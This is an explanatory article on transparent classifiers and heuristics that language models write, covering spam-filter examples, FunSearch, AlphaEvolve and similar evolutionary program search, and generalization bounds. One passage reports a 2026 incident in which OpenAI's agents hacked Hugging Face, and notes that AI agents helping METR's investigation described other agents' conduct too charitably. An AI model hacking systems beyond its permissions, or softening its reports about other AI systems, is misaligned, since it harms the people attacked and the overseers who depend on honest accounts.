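# Transparent classifiers and heuristics written by language models

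## What a transparent classifier or heuristic is

A transparent classifier is a program that assigns a case to one of several classes by steps that a person can read in its code. It might sort emails into spam and not spam, or loan applicants into likely and unlikely to repay. A transparent heuristic is a rule, also in readable code, that scores the available options and picks one, with no guarantee that it is the best. For example, a heuristic for loading vans might put each parcel in the fullest van that still has room for it.

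Programmers have long written such rules by hand, and since at least the 1980s they have also used statistical methods to build simple ones from data. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, can now write them as code on request. A person gives the model a description of the task and some examples, and the model writes a program that can then label new cases without running a neural network. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems from Google DeepMind, also automate the requests. In these systems, fixed code scores each program, and a language model writes new programs based on the best earlier ones.

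### A neural network and a five-line program

A neural network that filters spam takes a message as a list of numbers, such as a count for each of 1,000 common words. It multiplies those counts by weights, adds up the results, passes each sum through a simple curve, and repeats this with another set of weights to produce a single number. If that number is above a threshold, the network classifies the message as spam. A training algorithm sets the weights by measuring the error on messages that people have already labelled, adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeating this many thousands of times.

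Even a tiny network that filters messages, with 1,000 inputs, 50 units in the middle and one output, has 50,101 learned numbers, counting the constant that each unit adds. Anyone can print them out, but none of them stands for a fact such as "the recipient knows this sender", and reading them would tell a person next to nothing about which messages get through. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses "black box" for a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend or that its owner keeps secret.

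Here is a program for the same job, invented for illustration:

```python
def is_spam(msg):
    score = 2 * ("prize" in msg.text) + msg.links
    if msg.sender_known:
        score = score - 3
    return score >= 3
```

The test for the word "prize" counts as 1 if the word appears and 0 if it does not. If a stranger writes "Claim your prize now" and includes two links, the score is 2 + 2 = 4, and the program labels the message spam. If a colleague writes about the prize in the office raffle and includes one link, the score is 2 + 1 - 3 = 0, because the program subtracts 3 for a known sender, and the message goes through. A reader can also find a fault without running the program. An email from a job applicant the recipient has never met, with links to three samples of her work, scores 3 and is labeled spam.

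### Training data, held-out data and overfitting

Training data are the examples from which a person or an algorithm builds a classifier. A high score on them proves little, since a program could get one by storing every training message with its label. That would be an extreme case of overfitting, in which a classifier fits accidental features of its examples instead of the pattern behind them. The usual check is to score the classifier on held-out data, which were not used to write or select it.

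When a machine produces many candidates, the best score among them can be high by luck. If a thousand programs each label messages by tossing a coin, and all are scored on the same 20 messages, there is about a 72 percent chance that the best one gets 17 or more right. On new messages, that program will still be right only about half the time. Careful researchers therefore pick the best candidate on one set of cases, the validation data, and measure its accuracy on another.

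### Three forms of program

A language model can write the whole program. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) put labelled examples in a prompt, have the model propose complete Python functions, run every candidate, and keep the one with the fewest errors on validation data. In one of their tasks, the examples are numbers labelled prime or not prime, and the ideal answer is a primality test that works for numbers of any length. The five-line spam filter and a heuristic that scores vans are also whole programs. There is almost no limit on what such a program may do, so it can be arbitrarily hard to follow.

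A rule set is narrower: a list of if-then conditions whose order or votes decide the prediction. In an ordered list, the first condition that holds settles the matter. Rudin prints one for predicting re-arrest that has three rules and uses only age and the number of past crimes. In a weighted rule set, every rule that matches the case adds its weight to a total. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, have a language model write one rule at a time, as a short function that returns 1 if the rule covers a case and 0 if it does not. Ordinary code then computes the rule's weight:

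weight = ½ ln(p / q)

Each training case has an importance, and the importances sum to 1. p is the total importance of the positive cases that the rule covers, and q is the total importance of the negative cases it covers. A tiny constant added to both keeps the ratio p/q finite. If the rule "mentions a prize and comes from a stranger" covers spam with a total importance of 0.30 and legitimate mail with a total of 0.03, its weight is half of ln(0.30/0.03), or about 1.15.

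The classifier now gets a second rule, "three or more links", with weight 0.5, and a starting score of −0.8 that favours "not spam". A stranger's prize message with one link scores −0.8 + 1.15 = 0.35, which is above zero and so spam. The job applicant's letter with three links scores −0.8 + 0.5 = −0.3 and goes through. After adding each rule, the method lowers the importance of the cases that the rule classified correctly and raises the importance of those it got wrong, so that the next rule targets the remaining mistakes. In this example, the importance falls or rises by a factor of about 3.2. This reweighting is called boosting.

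Decision trees are similar to rule sets because every path through a tree is a chain of if-then conditions. Each node compares one feature of the case with a threshold and sends the case left or right, until the case reaches a leaf. The leaf holds a fixed answer, such as the most common label among the training cases that reached it. To grow a tree, an algorithm starts with a single leaf, looks for the feature and threshold that split its cases into two groups with labels as uniform as possible, and repeats this on the new leaves.

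A random forest grows many trees, each on a random sample of the cases and with random restrictions on the features, and averages their answers. Boosting grows trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors of the earlier ones. Both methods are common, strong baselines on tabular data, but they combine too many trees for anyone to follow, so *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists them as black boxes alongside neural networks.

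In the remaining form, the language model writes feature functions, which are pieces of code that each turn a raw case into one number, and a simple predictor uses those numbers. Poesia and Sampaio (2025), in *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, explain the idea with chess. A decision tree that can test only the contents of the 64 squares gets very little information from each test, and it can make a prediction about a position without ever testing the square where the queen stands.

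A few lines of code can compute the material difference in a chess position. With the usual values (pawn 1, knight and bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9), a queen, a rook and five pawns for White total 19, and two rooks and six pawns for Black total 16. The function returns 3, and even a very shallow tree can use that number to predict the winner better than chance. An ordinary algorithm fits the tree. To understand the prediction, a person has to read both the feature code and the tree.

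### Readable, simulatable, understood

The word "transparent" runs together three properties of a program. Code is readable when a person can follow each line. It is simulatable when a reader can work out the output for a new case from the text alone. Knowing why the steps lead to right answers is something else again, and code can be readable without either of the others. Here is a second invented spam filter, also five lines long:

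```python
def is_spam(msg):
    s = len(msg.text)
    for ch in msg.text:
        s = (31 * s + ord(ch)) % 1009
    return s < 400
```

`ord` gives the number by which the computer stores a character, and `%` takes the remainder after division. A first-year programming student could understand every line. But the only way to find out what the function does with a message is to work through it character by character, which takes 400 rounds of multiplication for a 400-character email. For the message "ho", the calculation starts at 2, moves to 31 × 2 + 104 = 166, and then to 31 × 166 + 111 = 5,257, which leaves 212 after division by 1,009. That is below 400, so the function labels "ho" as spam. The message "oh" ends at 422 and goes through, although the order of the two letters has no apparent connection to spam.

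Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) sets the standard for simulatability that most later writers use. Under this standard, a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time, though Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective. Even simple rules can fail the standard if there are too many of them, because a person can no longer work out the decision just by thinking (*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, 2020). Lipton concludes that rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a compact neural network could be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules.

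For this reason *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of its decision trees. Lipton also points out that a reader can follow a single prediction from a tree without understanding the whole tree. A tree ten levels deep can have 1,024 leaves, but any one prediction takes at most ten comparisons, which a reader can check in a minute. Bloat, which is growth in a program's length without a matching gain in its score, therefore reduces simulatability long before it makes any single line hard to read.

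Some code is easier to simulate than other code of the same length. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, name four properties that matter: whether the output changes at a steady rate with the input, whether it always moves in the same direction, whether it avoids sudden jumps, and how many variables there are. In the first spam filter, one more link always adds 1 to the score, while in the remainder function, changing one character can move the result up or down by a little or a lot.

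Suppose the first filter gains a line that labels a message spam whenever it contains exactly four commas. Anyone can apply this rule, so the program remains simulatable. The line might also raise the score on held-out data, perhaps because some spammer's template happens to have four commas, but a reader of the program would not know why it helps. Selbst and Barocas call such a rule nonintuitive, and reserve "inscrutable" for rules too complex, numerous and interdependent to follow. They describe simulation as a "remarkably flat and functional definition of understanding", though they also treat it as the minimum. One of their examples is US credit law, which requires lenders to give reasons to the people they turn down, but lets them comply without showing that the reasons are good.

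Philosophers of science have met the same difficulty in ordinary software. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, argues that a person must understand how the code as written brings about the result, as well as be able to read it. She discusses kludges, which are local fixes that make a program work for no principled reason (the comma rule is one), and genetic programming, an older technique that evolves programs through random swaps and mutations and often produces long, unintuitive code. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, set a stricter standard. They call an idea in evolved code interesting only if it gives insight into why the method works and a person can pass it on without the code.

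Transparency also depends on the reader. Singh and colleagues call a model simulatable when a language model, rather than a person, can answer questions about the model's behaviour from its printed text. A program could pass that test and still be too hard for most people to understand. The way the program was produced remains obscure to any reader. Lipton uses the term algorithmic transparency for a learning procedure whose workings people understand, as they do for simple linear models. A program from a language model lacks that kind of transparency because a very large neural network wrote it.

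### Why people want such programs

Rudin stresses that people can inspect a transparent model. A model that people can read is its own explanation, whereas a separate explanation of a black box only approximates it. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and nobody knows which cases those are. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of re-arrest that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The score does not depend on the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this.

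Reading a classifier can also reveal errors that testing on held-out data does not. Researchers usually split one collection at random into training and held-out data, so a pattern peculiar to that collection appears in both. Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Fewer of those patients had died because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withheld from patients with asthma the care that had lowered their risk. No held-out score would have shown the problem, but a doctor who saw a line subtracting risk for asthma would probably have objected.

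A person can then correct the line. To fix the spam filter's treatment of job applicants, they change how many points a link adds and test the result. A neural network has no line like this, so its owner would have to collect more examples and train it further. Kumar and colleagues describe a recent case in which investigators preferred simple code to a model's judgement. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. Its researchers worked with AI agents to write simple regexes (patterns for matching text) that sorted the messages. These AI agents could have labelled the messages directly, but METR reported that they tended to describe other agents' conduct too charitably.

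Programs also take little compute to run. The spam filter does a few operations on an ordinary processor, while large neural networks, as Poesia and Sampaio point out, need specialised hardware to run efficiently.

Transparency has drawbacks. Selbst and Barocas observe that published source code helps only those who can read code. People can also exploit a rule they can see. A spammer who read the five-line filter would write "pr1ze" and use at most two links. Lipton describes borrowers who raise their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, which does not improve their ability to repay.

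These advantages matter only if the program gets enough cases right. So one question is how accurate programs written by language models are compared with neural networks and other strong baselines on the same held-out data. Rudin calls it a myth that more accurate models must be less interpretable, but her claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as tables with columns for age and income. Images and raw text are harder, and accuracy there depends a good deal on whether a language model can write useful features.

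The other question is whether people can still read the programs after an automated search has revised them many times. A search that scores programs only by their correct answers gives the comma rule as much credit as a rule with a reason behind it.

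## How a language model searches for programs

Automated search for programs is older than language models. The computer scientist John Koza turned one method, genetic programming, into a field of research around 1990. A computer starts with a population of random programs, scores each one on a task, and uses the better ones as parents for the next generation. Mutation changes one parent at random, for instance by replacing a plus sign with a minus. Crossover cuts a piece out of one parent and pastes it into another.

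*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) describes two obstacles that have kept this from working on harder problems. A researcher often has to list in advance the functions, variables and control structures that the programs may use, which takes expertise and limits what the search can find. The changes are also random, and a tiny change to code can reverse what it does. If a mutation turns `>=` into `<` in the last line of the spam filter, the program delivers the spam and blocks everything else. Useful improvements often need several changes that fit together, such as a new variable and a line that uses it, and random mutation rarely makes them all at once.

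### Language models as mutation operators

Lehman and colleagues replaced random mutation with a language model trained on diffs from GitHub. A diff is a record of edits to files, and each one came with a short message describing the edit. Given a program and a message such as "Small change to make_walker function", the model writes an edit that a programmer might have made.

One experiment compared random mutation with a language model at repairing a function that should add four bits and return the remainder after division by two. The function contained up to five bugs: four misnamed variables and a division by three instead of two. In 100,000 attempts, random mutation never repaired all five in one step, but the language model, with only 300 million parameters, sometimes did.

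In the main experiment, the model edited Python programs that build simulated walking robots. Starting from one mediocre design written by hand, the search produced hundreds of thousands of working programs. It used an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which sorts candidates into a grid by features other than the score and keeps the best candidate in each cell. A slow robot with an unusual shape therefore stays in the grid until the search finds a faster one of the same shape, and until then the model can still edit the slow robot's program into something better.

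*Language Model Crossover* (2023) put several parent programs into one prompt and let the model continue the pattern, so the model also performed crossover. On the same robots, about 30 percent of the programs from a model with six billion parameters were valid.

### FunSearch step by step

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch. It uses an ordinary code-writing language model, which the team did not train further on their problems. A person supplies a first version of the program, which can be trivial, and an evaluator, which is fixed code that runs a candidate program and returns its score.

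The person usually also writes a skeleton, meaning the parts of the program that stay fixed, and leaves one function for the model to rewrite. Here is an invented skeleton for loading vans that each hold 10 units:

```python
def load(parcels):
    room = [10] * len(parcels)
    for parcel in parcels:
        fits = [v for v in range(len(room)) if room[v] >= parcel]
        best = max(fits, key=lambda v: priority(parcel, room[v]))
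        room[best] -= parcel
    return sum(r < 10 for r in room)

def evaluate(days):
    return [-load(day) for day in days]
```

`load` takes the parcels one at a time, finds the vans with enough room, and calls `priority` on each. It puts the parcel in the van with the highest priority, or the first such van if there is a tie. `evaluate` returns the negative of the number of vans for each day, so a higher score is better. The model writes only `priority`. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that a skeleton improves results because the model focuses on the critical part and has fewer chances to make a mistake that ruins the whole program.

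Suppose there are three test days, with parcels of 5, 6, 4 and 5 on the first, 5, 6, 3, 4 and 2 on the second, and 4, 7, 3 and 6 on the third. The search has three programs so far:

| Program | Body of `priority` | Vans used on days 1, 2, 3 | Mean score | Characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | `return 0` | 3, 2, 3 | −2.67 | 8 |
| B | `return parcel - room` | 2, 3, 2 | −2.33 | 20 |
| C | `return -1 * (room - parcel) + 0 * parcel` | 2, 3, 2 | −2.33 | 40 |

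Program A puts each parcel in the first van with room. Program B puts it in the fullest van with room. Program C does the same as B in a clumsier way.

FunSearch groups programs by their signature, which is the list of their scores on the separate test inputs. B and C have the same signature and form one cluster, while A is alone in another. A has the worse mean, but only A manages day 2 with two vans. The clusters keep programs like A from being crowded out by many copies of the current best program.

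To choose a program, FunSearch first picks a cluster, with a probability that depends on the cluster's score:

P(cluster i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

T = T₀ × (1 − (n mod N) / N)

Here sᵢ is the score of cluster i (the mean, in this example), n is the number of programs found so far in this population, and T₀ and N are constants that the user sets. When T, called the temperature, is high, the choice is nearly random, and when it is close to zero, the search almost always picks the highest-scoring cluster. As n grows, T falls steadily from T₀ towards zero, and jumps back to T₀ each time n reaches a multiple of N.

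With T₀ = 0.5, N = 1,000 and three programs, T is almost exactly 0.5. The cluster of B and C has a probability of 66 percent, and A's cluster has 34 percent. If the scores were still the same after 800 programs, T would be 0.1 and the better cluster would have a probability of 97 percent.

Within a cluster, shorter programs are more likely:

weight = exp(−(length − shortest) / (longest × T_program))

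The formula in the published article has a sign error. It measures length as a negative number and then divides by another negative number, which would favour longer programs, although the article describes a preference for shorter ones. The version above corrects the sign. With T_program = 1, B has a weight of 1 and C has a weight of exp(−20/40), or 0.61, so B has 62 percent of the cluster's probability and C has 38 percent. The overall probabilities are 34 percent for A, 41 percent for B and 25 percent for C.

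This is a weak form of parsimony pressure, which is any method that makes a search prefer shorter programs. The fraction inside the exponential is always below 1, so at this temperature the shortest program in a cluster is never more than 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as the longest. Length matters only between programs with identical scores. A 4,000-character program that saved one van on one day would have its own signature, so its length would not matter.

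FunSearch draws two programs in this way. Suppose they are A and B. It sorts them from worse to better, numbers them, and adds the first line of a function that does not exist yet:

```python
def priority_v0(parcel, room):
    return 0

def priority_v1(parcel, room):
    return parcel - room

def priority_v2(parcel, room):
```

The natural continuation of this text is an even better version of the program. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that two programs in the prompt work better than one, with little gain from more. Suppose the model writes `return 1 if room == parcel else 0`. If a parcel exactly fills the room left in a van, this new program, D, puts it there. Otherwise, D picks the first van with room, as A does. The evaluator runs D, which needs two vans on each of the three days. That is the minimum, because each day's parcels add up to 20. D starts a new cluster with a score of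 −2, and that cluster now has a 56 percent chance of supplying each program in the next prompt. If D had crashed, run out of time or memory, or returned something invalid, FunSearch would have discarded it.

FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs, called islands, each of which starts with a copy of the user's first program. It builds each prompt from programs on one randomly chosen island and adds the new program to the same island. Every four hours, it deletes all the programs on the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest. It then restarts each empty island with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. A single population can get stuck when no small change to any of its programs helps, and the resets remove such populations and give more time to the promising ones.

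Romera-Paredes and colleagues typically ran 15 copies of the language model alongside 150 evaluators, and used about a million samples from the model for their results. They chose a fast model over a better one. They estimate in the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* that a run with two million samples costs $800 to $1,400 on rented machines. They also built a version with random mutations, but kept having to add operations by hand, although they knew what good programs looked like.

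They think the model does not use much knowledge of the problem. They describe it as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs that sometimes contain an interesting idea, which the evaluator and the selection then pick out. Controlled comparisons are needed to tell whether the islands and the selection work better than asking the model many times.

The method suits problems with a fast evaluator, a score that reflects small improvements, and a part of the program that a person can isolate for the model to rewrite. Theorem proving is a poor fit because it is hard to give a failed proof a useful score. A spam filter, like other classifiers, meets these conditions well. The evaluator would run each candidate filter on labelled messages and return the fraction it classifies correctly. The fixed skeleton could hold the threshold, while the model rewrites the function that computes each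 message's spam score.

### What AlphaEvolve changed

FunSearch evolves a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) present a successor from the same company that evolves whole files, up to hundreds of lines long, in any programming language. They report that it needs thousands of samples, while FunSearch needed millions.

The user marks the blocks of a file that the model may change, and the rest of the file is the skeleton. The model usually returns a list of edits, each containing an exact passage from the current program and its replacement. This lets the model change distant lines together without copying the code between them. For very short code, the user can ask for a complete rewrite.

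FunSearch had gained nothing from larger models, but AlphaEvolve does better as the model improves. Novikov and colleagues combined two Google models, the faster Gemini 2.0 Flash, which supplied most of the candidates, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro, which supplied occasional better ones. The prompt is also much richer than FunSearch's and can contain earlier programs with their scores and outputs, written instructions, equations and whole research papers. The model can write some of the instructions itself, which evolve in a second database alongside the programs.

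The evaluator can test a new program in stages, starting with small, easy tests and moving on to harder ones only if the program does well enough. This rejects weak candidates sooner. Because AlphaEvolve needs so few samples, Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 compute-hours to test a single candidate. FunSearch needed an evaluator that finished within 20 minutes on one processor.

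AlphaEvolve can also optimize several scores at once, such as the number of vans and the time the program takes to choose one. Novikov and colleagues found that extra scores often improved the result even when they cared about only one. They suspect that programs that excel on different scores are built differently, and that including a mix of them in the prompt leads the model to more varied ideas.

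They describe the database only in outline, as a combination of islands and MAP-Elites. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of the features that keep the population diverse. A grid with length as one of its axes keeps both the best short program and the best long one. It doesn't favor short programs, so the long one still wins if it scores higher.

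Often the user wants only the solution that an evolved program finds, and has little reason to read the program's code. For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved a search program, gave it a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best known solution, and then evolved another program to improve on that result. Readability matters more when the program itself will be used, as with the job-scheduling rule that Google evolved for its data centres.

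### Evolving an idea together with its code

*Evolution of Heuristics* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) presents EoH, a method developed independently of FunSearch. Each member of its population has a thought, which describes the idea in a few sentences, along with the code and a score. The model always writes the thought before the code. For program B, the thought might be "put each parcel where it leaves the least space".

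EoH uses five different requests to produce new heuristics. Two of them show the model several existing heuristics, called parents (five in the experiments), and ask it either to write one as different from them as possible or to identify an idea they share and build a new one on it. The other three show it one parent and ask it to improve the heuristic, change its numerical settings, or remove redundant parts. With a population of N, each request runs N times per generation, and the N best of the old and new heuristics survive. A heuristic's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to 1/(r + N), where r is its rank, so in a population of 20 the best is less than twice as likely to be picked as the worst. For packing items into bins, 20 generations of this size produce about 2,000 new heuristics, a small fraction of what FunSearch used.

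The thought helps readers by giving them a plain English sentence to start with. But the evaluator runs only the code, so nothing in the loop checks that the thought describes it correctly. If later changes to the code make the thought wrong, it can go uncorrected because a wrong description doesn't lower the score.

### Open systems

Google has not released AlphaEvolve's code (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026, *ImprovEvolve*), and other groups have built their own versions.

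*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025), from the company Sakana AI, aims to use fewer samples. One of its rules for choosing a parent multiplies two numbers. The first rises from 0 to 1 as the program's score climbs past the median of its island, and the second is 1/(1 + the number of offspring it already has). A program at the median with no offspring gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, while an excellent one with nine offspring gets at most 0.1, so the search does not keep choosing the same parent. The model then edits the parent, rewrites it or combines it with another program. Before running the result, ShinkaEvolve compares its code numerically with the other programs on the island, and if the similarity is above a threshold such as 0.95, a language model decides whether the difference is meaningful. This filter can avoid unnecessary tests because it compares the programs' text, unlike FunSearch's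 clusters, which compare their results on the tests. ShinkaEvolve also sends more requests to whichever language model has recently produced the biggest improvements, and every few generations it adds a summary of what has worked to the prompt. Lange and colleagues report that 150 programs were enough to beat AlphaEvolve's result on fitting 26 circles into a square.

OpenEvolve stays closer to AlphaEvolve. It sorts programs into a MAP-Elites grid. Code length is one of the built-in axes and has ten levels in one of the example settings. Several islands evolve in parallel and pass programs around a ring. In the example settings, a prompt contains the three best programs, two chosen for variety, and error messages and warnings from earlier runs. Users can also turn on staged tests and have a language model grade code quality. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a later system and reports that it beat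 both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with equal budgets.

### What the evaluator leaves out

Program D scored perfectly on its three test days but has a serious weakness. It looks for a van with exactly the right amount of room, which works when all the parcel sizes are whole numbers. If the first day's parcel of size 4 is changed to 3.9, no van matches exactly, so D falls back on the first van with room and needs three vans, while B still needs two. None of the test days included a fractional size, so this weakness did not affect D's score.

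Kravatskiy and colleagues had a similar problem when they used an existing open system to evolve a program that packs 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. When they ran the best program on more than 11, the hexagons overlapped, which the rules forbid. Their own method evolves separate functions for creating, improving and disturbing a packing, and its program for 11 hexagons also worked for other numbers of hexagons.

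People have to find and close these gaps. The FunSearch team wanted bin-packing heuristics that would work on problems of any size, so it excluded functions that explicitly used the number of bins. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out the hidden constraints and the scoring that would lead it to valid solutions.

The evaluator usually doesn't measure readability. B and C have the same score, although the redundant `+ 0 * parcel` makes C harder to read. FunSearch makes C slightly less likely to become a parent, and EoH sometimes asks the model to remove redundant parts, but in EoH the simpler version must still earn its place in the population by its score alone. Novikov and colleagues mention simplicity as a quality that is hard to capture in an evaluation function. AlphaEvolve lets the user have a language model grade it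 and add the grade to the other scores. Simplicity then counts, but only if the user chooses this option and only as the grading model judges it.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch's programs tend to be readable. They say this is because the search favours short programs and the language model, unlike random mutation, tends to write code like the human code it learned from. However, they are mostly comparing the programs with long lists of numbers, such as a solution made up of more than 200,000 vectors, and almost any program is easier to read than that. In preliminary experiments, Kravatskiy and colleagues sorted programs by code complexity as well as by score, hoping to get better scores, and dropped the idea because it did not help.

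## Theory: when a short program can be expected to work

Program D's perfect score did not carry over to fractional parcels. Learning theory gives reasons to expect that a short program will stay accurate on new cases, and a separate reason to expect that an accurate, simple program exists. All of these reasons depend on conditions, some of which are impossible to check.

### The Occam bound

Suppose a person writes a spam filter and then tests it on n messages. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the test flatters the filter by more than ε:

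P(true error − error on the n messages > ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

With 2,000 messages, the chance that the true error is more than 3 percentage points above the measured one is at most 2.7 percent. This holds only if the person chose the filter before seeing those messages. If a search picked the filter because it scored well on them, much of the score may be luck, since the best of many filters can score well by chance.

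The Occam bound deals with this by sharing out a fixed allowance for bad luck, δ, among all possible programs. A program of L bits gets the share δ × 2^−L. Setting exp(−2nε²) equal to that share and solving for ε gives

true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every program at once, so it holds for whichever program a search returns, however the search found it.

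The shares must not add up to more than δ. In *IML Lecture 5*, Shalev-Shwartz proves this with a coin, using Python programs as the example. Someone tosses a fair coin repeatedly, writes down a 0 or a 1 each time, and stops when the sequence spells out a program. If no program's code is the beginning of another's, which an end marker guarantees, the chance of spelling out a particular program of L bits is 2^−L, and the chances for all programs cannot add up to more than 1.

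With n = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, consider a program of 50 characters, or 400 bits at 8 bits each. Then L ln 2 is 277 and ln(1/δ) is 3. Their sum divided by 4,000 is 0.070, and the square root of that, which is added to the training error, is 0.26. If the program mislabels 5 percent of the training messages, the bound guarantees only that it mislabels at most 31 percent of all messages. For a program of 500 characters, or 4,000 bits, the added term is 0.83, which makes the guarantee useless because tossing a coin has an error of 0.5. The five-line spam filter has about 140 characters, and its added term is 0.44. Reducing that term to 0.05 would take about 156,000 labelled messages.

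Under this bound, the shorter of two programs with the same training score has the better guarantee, which is one justification for parsimony pressure. But the bound is very loose. If the 2,000 messages are instead held-out data and the filter was fixed in advance, the added term is 0.027 whatever the filter's length. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) recommends reporting results with this kind of test-set bound, and presents training-set bounds as a possible guide to designing learning algorithms.

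Picking the best of a million candidates by their scores on the held-out messages raises the term only to 0.065, as long as none of the candidates depends on those messages. In a loop like FunSearch, earlier scores shape later programs, so this calculation does not apply to the cases the evaluator uses, though the Occam bound still does.

The bound limits the gap between a program's error on the training cases and its error on future ones, but both errors can still be large. For example, a program that labels every message as spam is very short, so its training score is a reliable estimate of its future score, but it is a bad filter. The bound also assumes that the training cases and the future ones are drawn independently from the same source, so it no longer applies once spammers change their wording, for example by writing "pr1ze" instead of "prize".

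### What counts as short

The weights 2^−L are only one way to share out the allowance. Any weights will do if they add up to at most 1 and someone fixes them before seeing the data. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, use the probability p that a language model gives to the program. For a program that matches all n examples, their bound is

true error ≤ (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / n

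This bound has no square root because a perfect score is stronger evidence than an imperfect one. In the general bound, the same substitution replaces L ln 2 with ln(1/p), so a program counts as log₂(1/p) bits long. Suppose a language model splits the spam filter into 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each a probability of one half. The filter then counts as 50 bits long instead of 1,120, and the added term for 2,000 messages drops from 0.44 to 0.10.

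Under such a prior, a program has a short description length if its text is familiar to the language model. A 40-line textbook algorithm may have a shorter description length than one line of arbitrary constants. Two programs that behave identically can also have different description lengths, because the model assigns probabilities to their text. A short description length does not make a program simulatable. The remainder filter, for example, resembles a common way of hashing text, so a language model would probably assign it a fairly high probability.

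Researchers have applied the same method to prompts for language models. In *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023), the prompts with the best guarantees are those that score well on the training data and are likely under the language model. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) uses more informative priors to get usable bounds on small data sets, where classical bounds often guarantee nothing.

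A good prior also reduces the number of labels a person must supply. Chan and Cotterell's method chooses which inputs to ask about. Suppose the right program has a prior probability of 1/1,024 and every answer rules out at least half of the remaining probability. The method then stops after at most ten questions. Guaranteeing an error below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence would take about 1,000 labels if the inputs were chosen at random. The ten answers are enough only if no more probable program with different behaviour also fits them. On CodeARC, a benchmark in which an agent must work out a hidden function by querying it, the method beat an agent that used only the language model by up to 22 percentage points. Chan and Cotterell found that the model's poorly calibrated probabilities limited the method's performance.

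If the prompt contains the training examples, or if the language model saw the data set during its own training, then p depends on the data and the guarantee no longer follows. The bound also applies to models other than programs. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) measures the length of a trained model by the size of its stored file and describes informative guarantees for networks with millions or even billions of parameters. By this measure, a network with many parameters can still be short if it compresses well.

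### Proposing programs and checking them

Even a tiny program is hard to find by exhaustive search, because there are about 10²¹ ten-character strings over a 128-character alphabet. Singhal and colleagues instead have a language model propose programs and keep the one that scores best on validation data. They put 100 of their 200 labelled examples in the prompt, use the other 100 for validation, and give the model up to five separate tries. The model never sees the validation results, so this is repeated sampling without evolutionary search.

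If a fraction p of the model's proposals are good, then k tries include at least one good program with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If one proposal in ten is good, five tries succeed 41 percent of the time, and it takes 36 to reach 97.5 percent. Validation examples are then needed to identify a good program. If one of five candidates gets all 100 validation examples right, its true error is at most 4.6 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

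Most of the 13 tasks use inputs of 100 binary or decimal digits. In one of them, the label depends on whether the number of ones in ten secret positions is odd or even. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose the positions. A wrong choice agrees with the label only half the time, so the chance that any wrong choice fits 100 examples is less than 1 in 10¹⁶, and the examples almost certainly determine the right one. Gradient training has trouble finding it, because a network that uses nine of the ten positions still predicts no better than chance, so getting closer doesn't reduce its error. In the trace that Singhal and colleagues recorded, GPT-5 instead solved a system of linear equations in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

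The table gives accuracy on 10,000 new examples, where guessing scores 50 percent. The networks have between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, and each figure is the best of three.

| Task | Program, GPT-5 running code | Program, GPT-5 without running code | Network trained from scratch | Fine-tuned network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten secret positions | 100 | 50.4 | 51.3 | 50.7 |
| Palindromes | 100 | 50.0 | 51.6 | 49.7 |
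| Balanced brackets | 100 | 79.9 | 51.5 | 52.7 |
| Prime numbers | 100 | 52.9 | 58.8 | 58.9 |
| Is the number plus 47 prime? | 80.6 | 64.0 | 56.0 | 60.3 |
| Parity of a SHA-256 hash | 50.1 | 50.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 |

GPT-5 with tools reached 100 percent on ten of the 13 tasks. The networks had the same 200 examples, which is very few for a model of that size. But when Singhal and colleagues trained a network of 75 million parameters on 100,000 examples, it fitted almost all of them and still scored only 50.7 percent on the secret positions and 59.9 percent on primes. They also chose the fine-tuning settings by test accuracy, which if anything overstates the accuracy of the fine-tuned networks.

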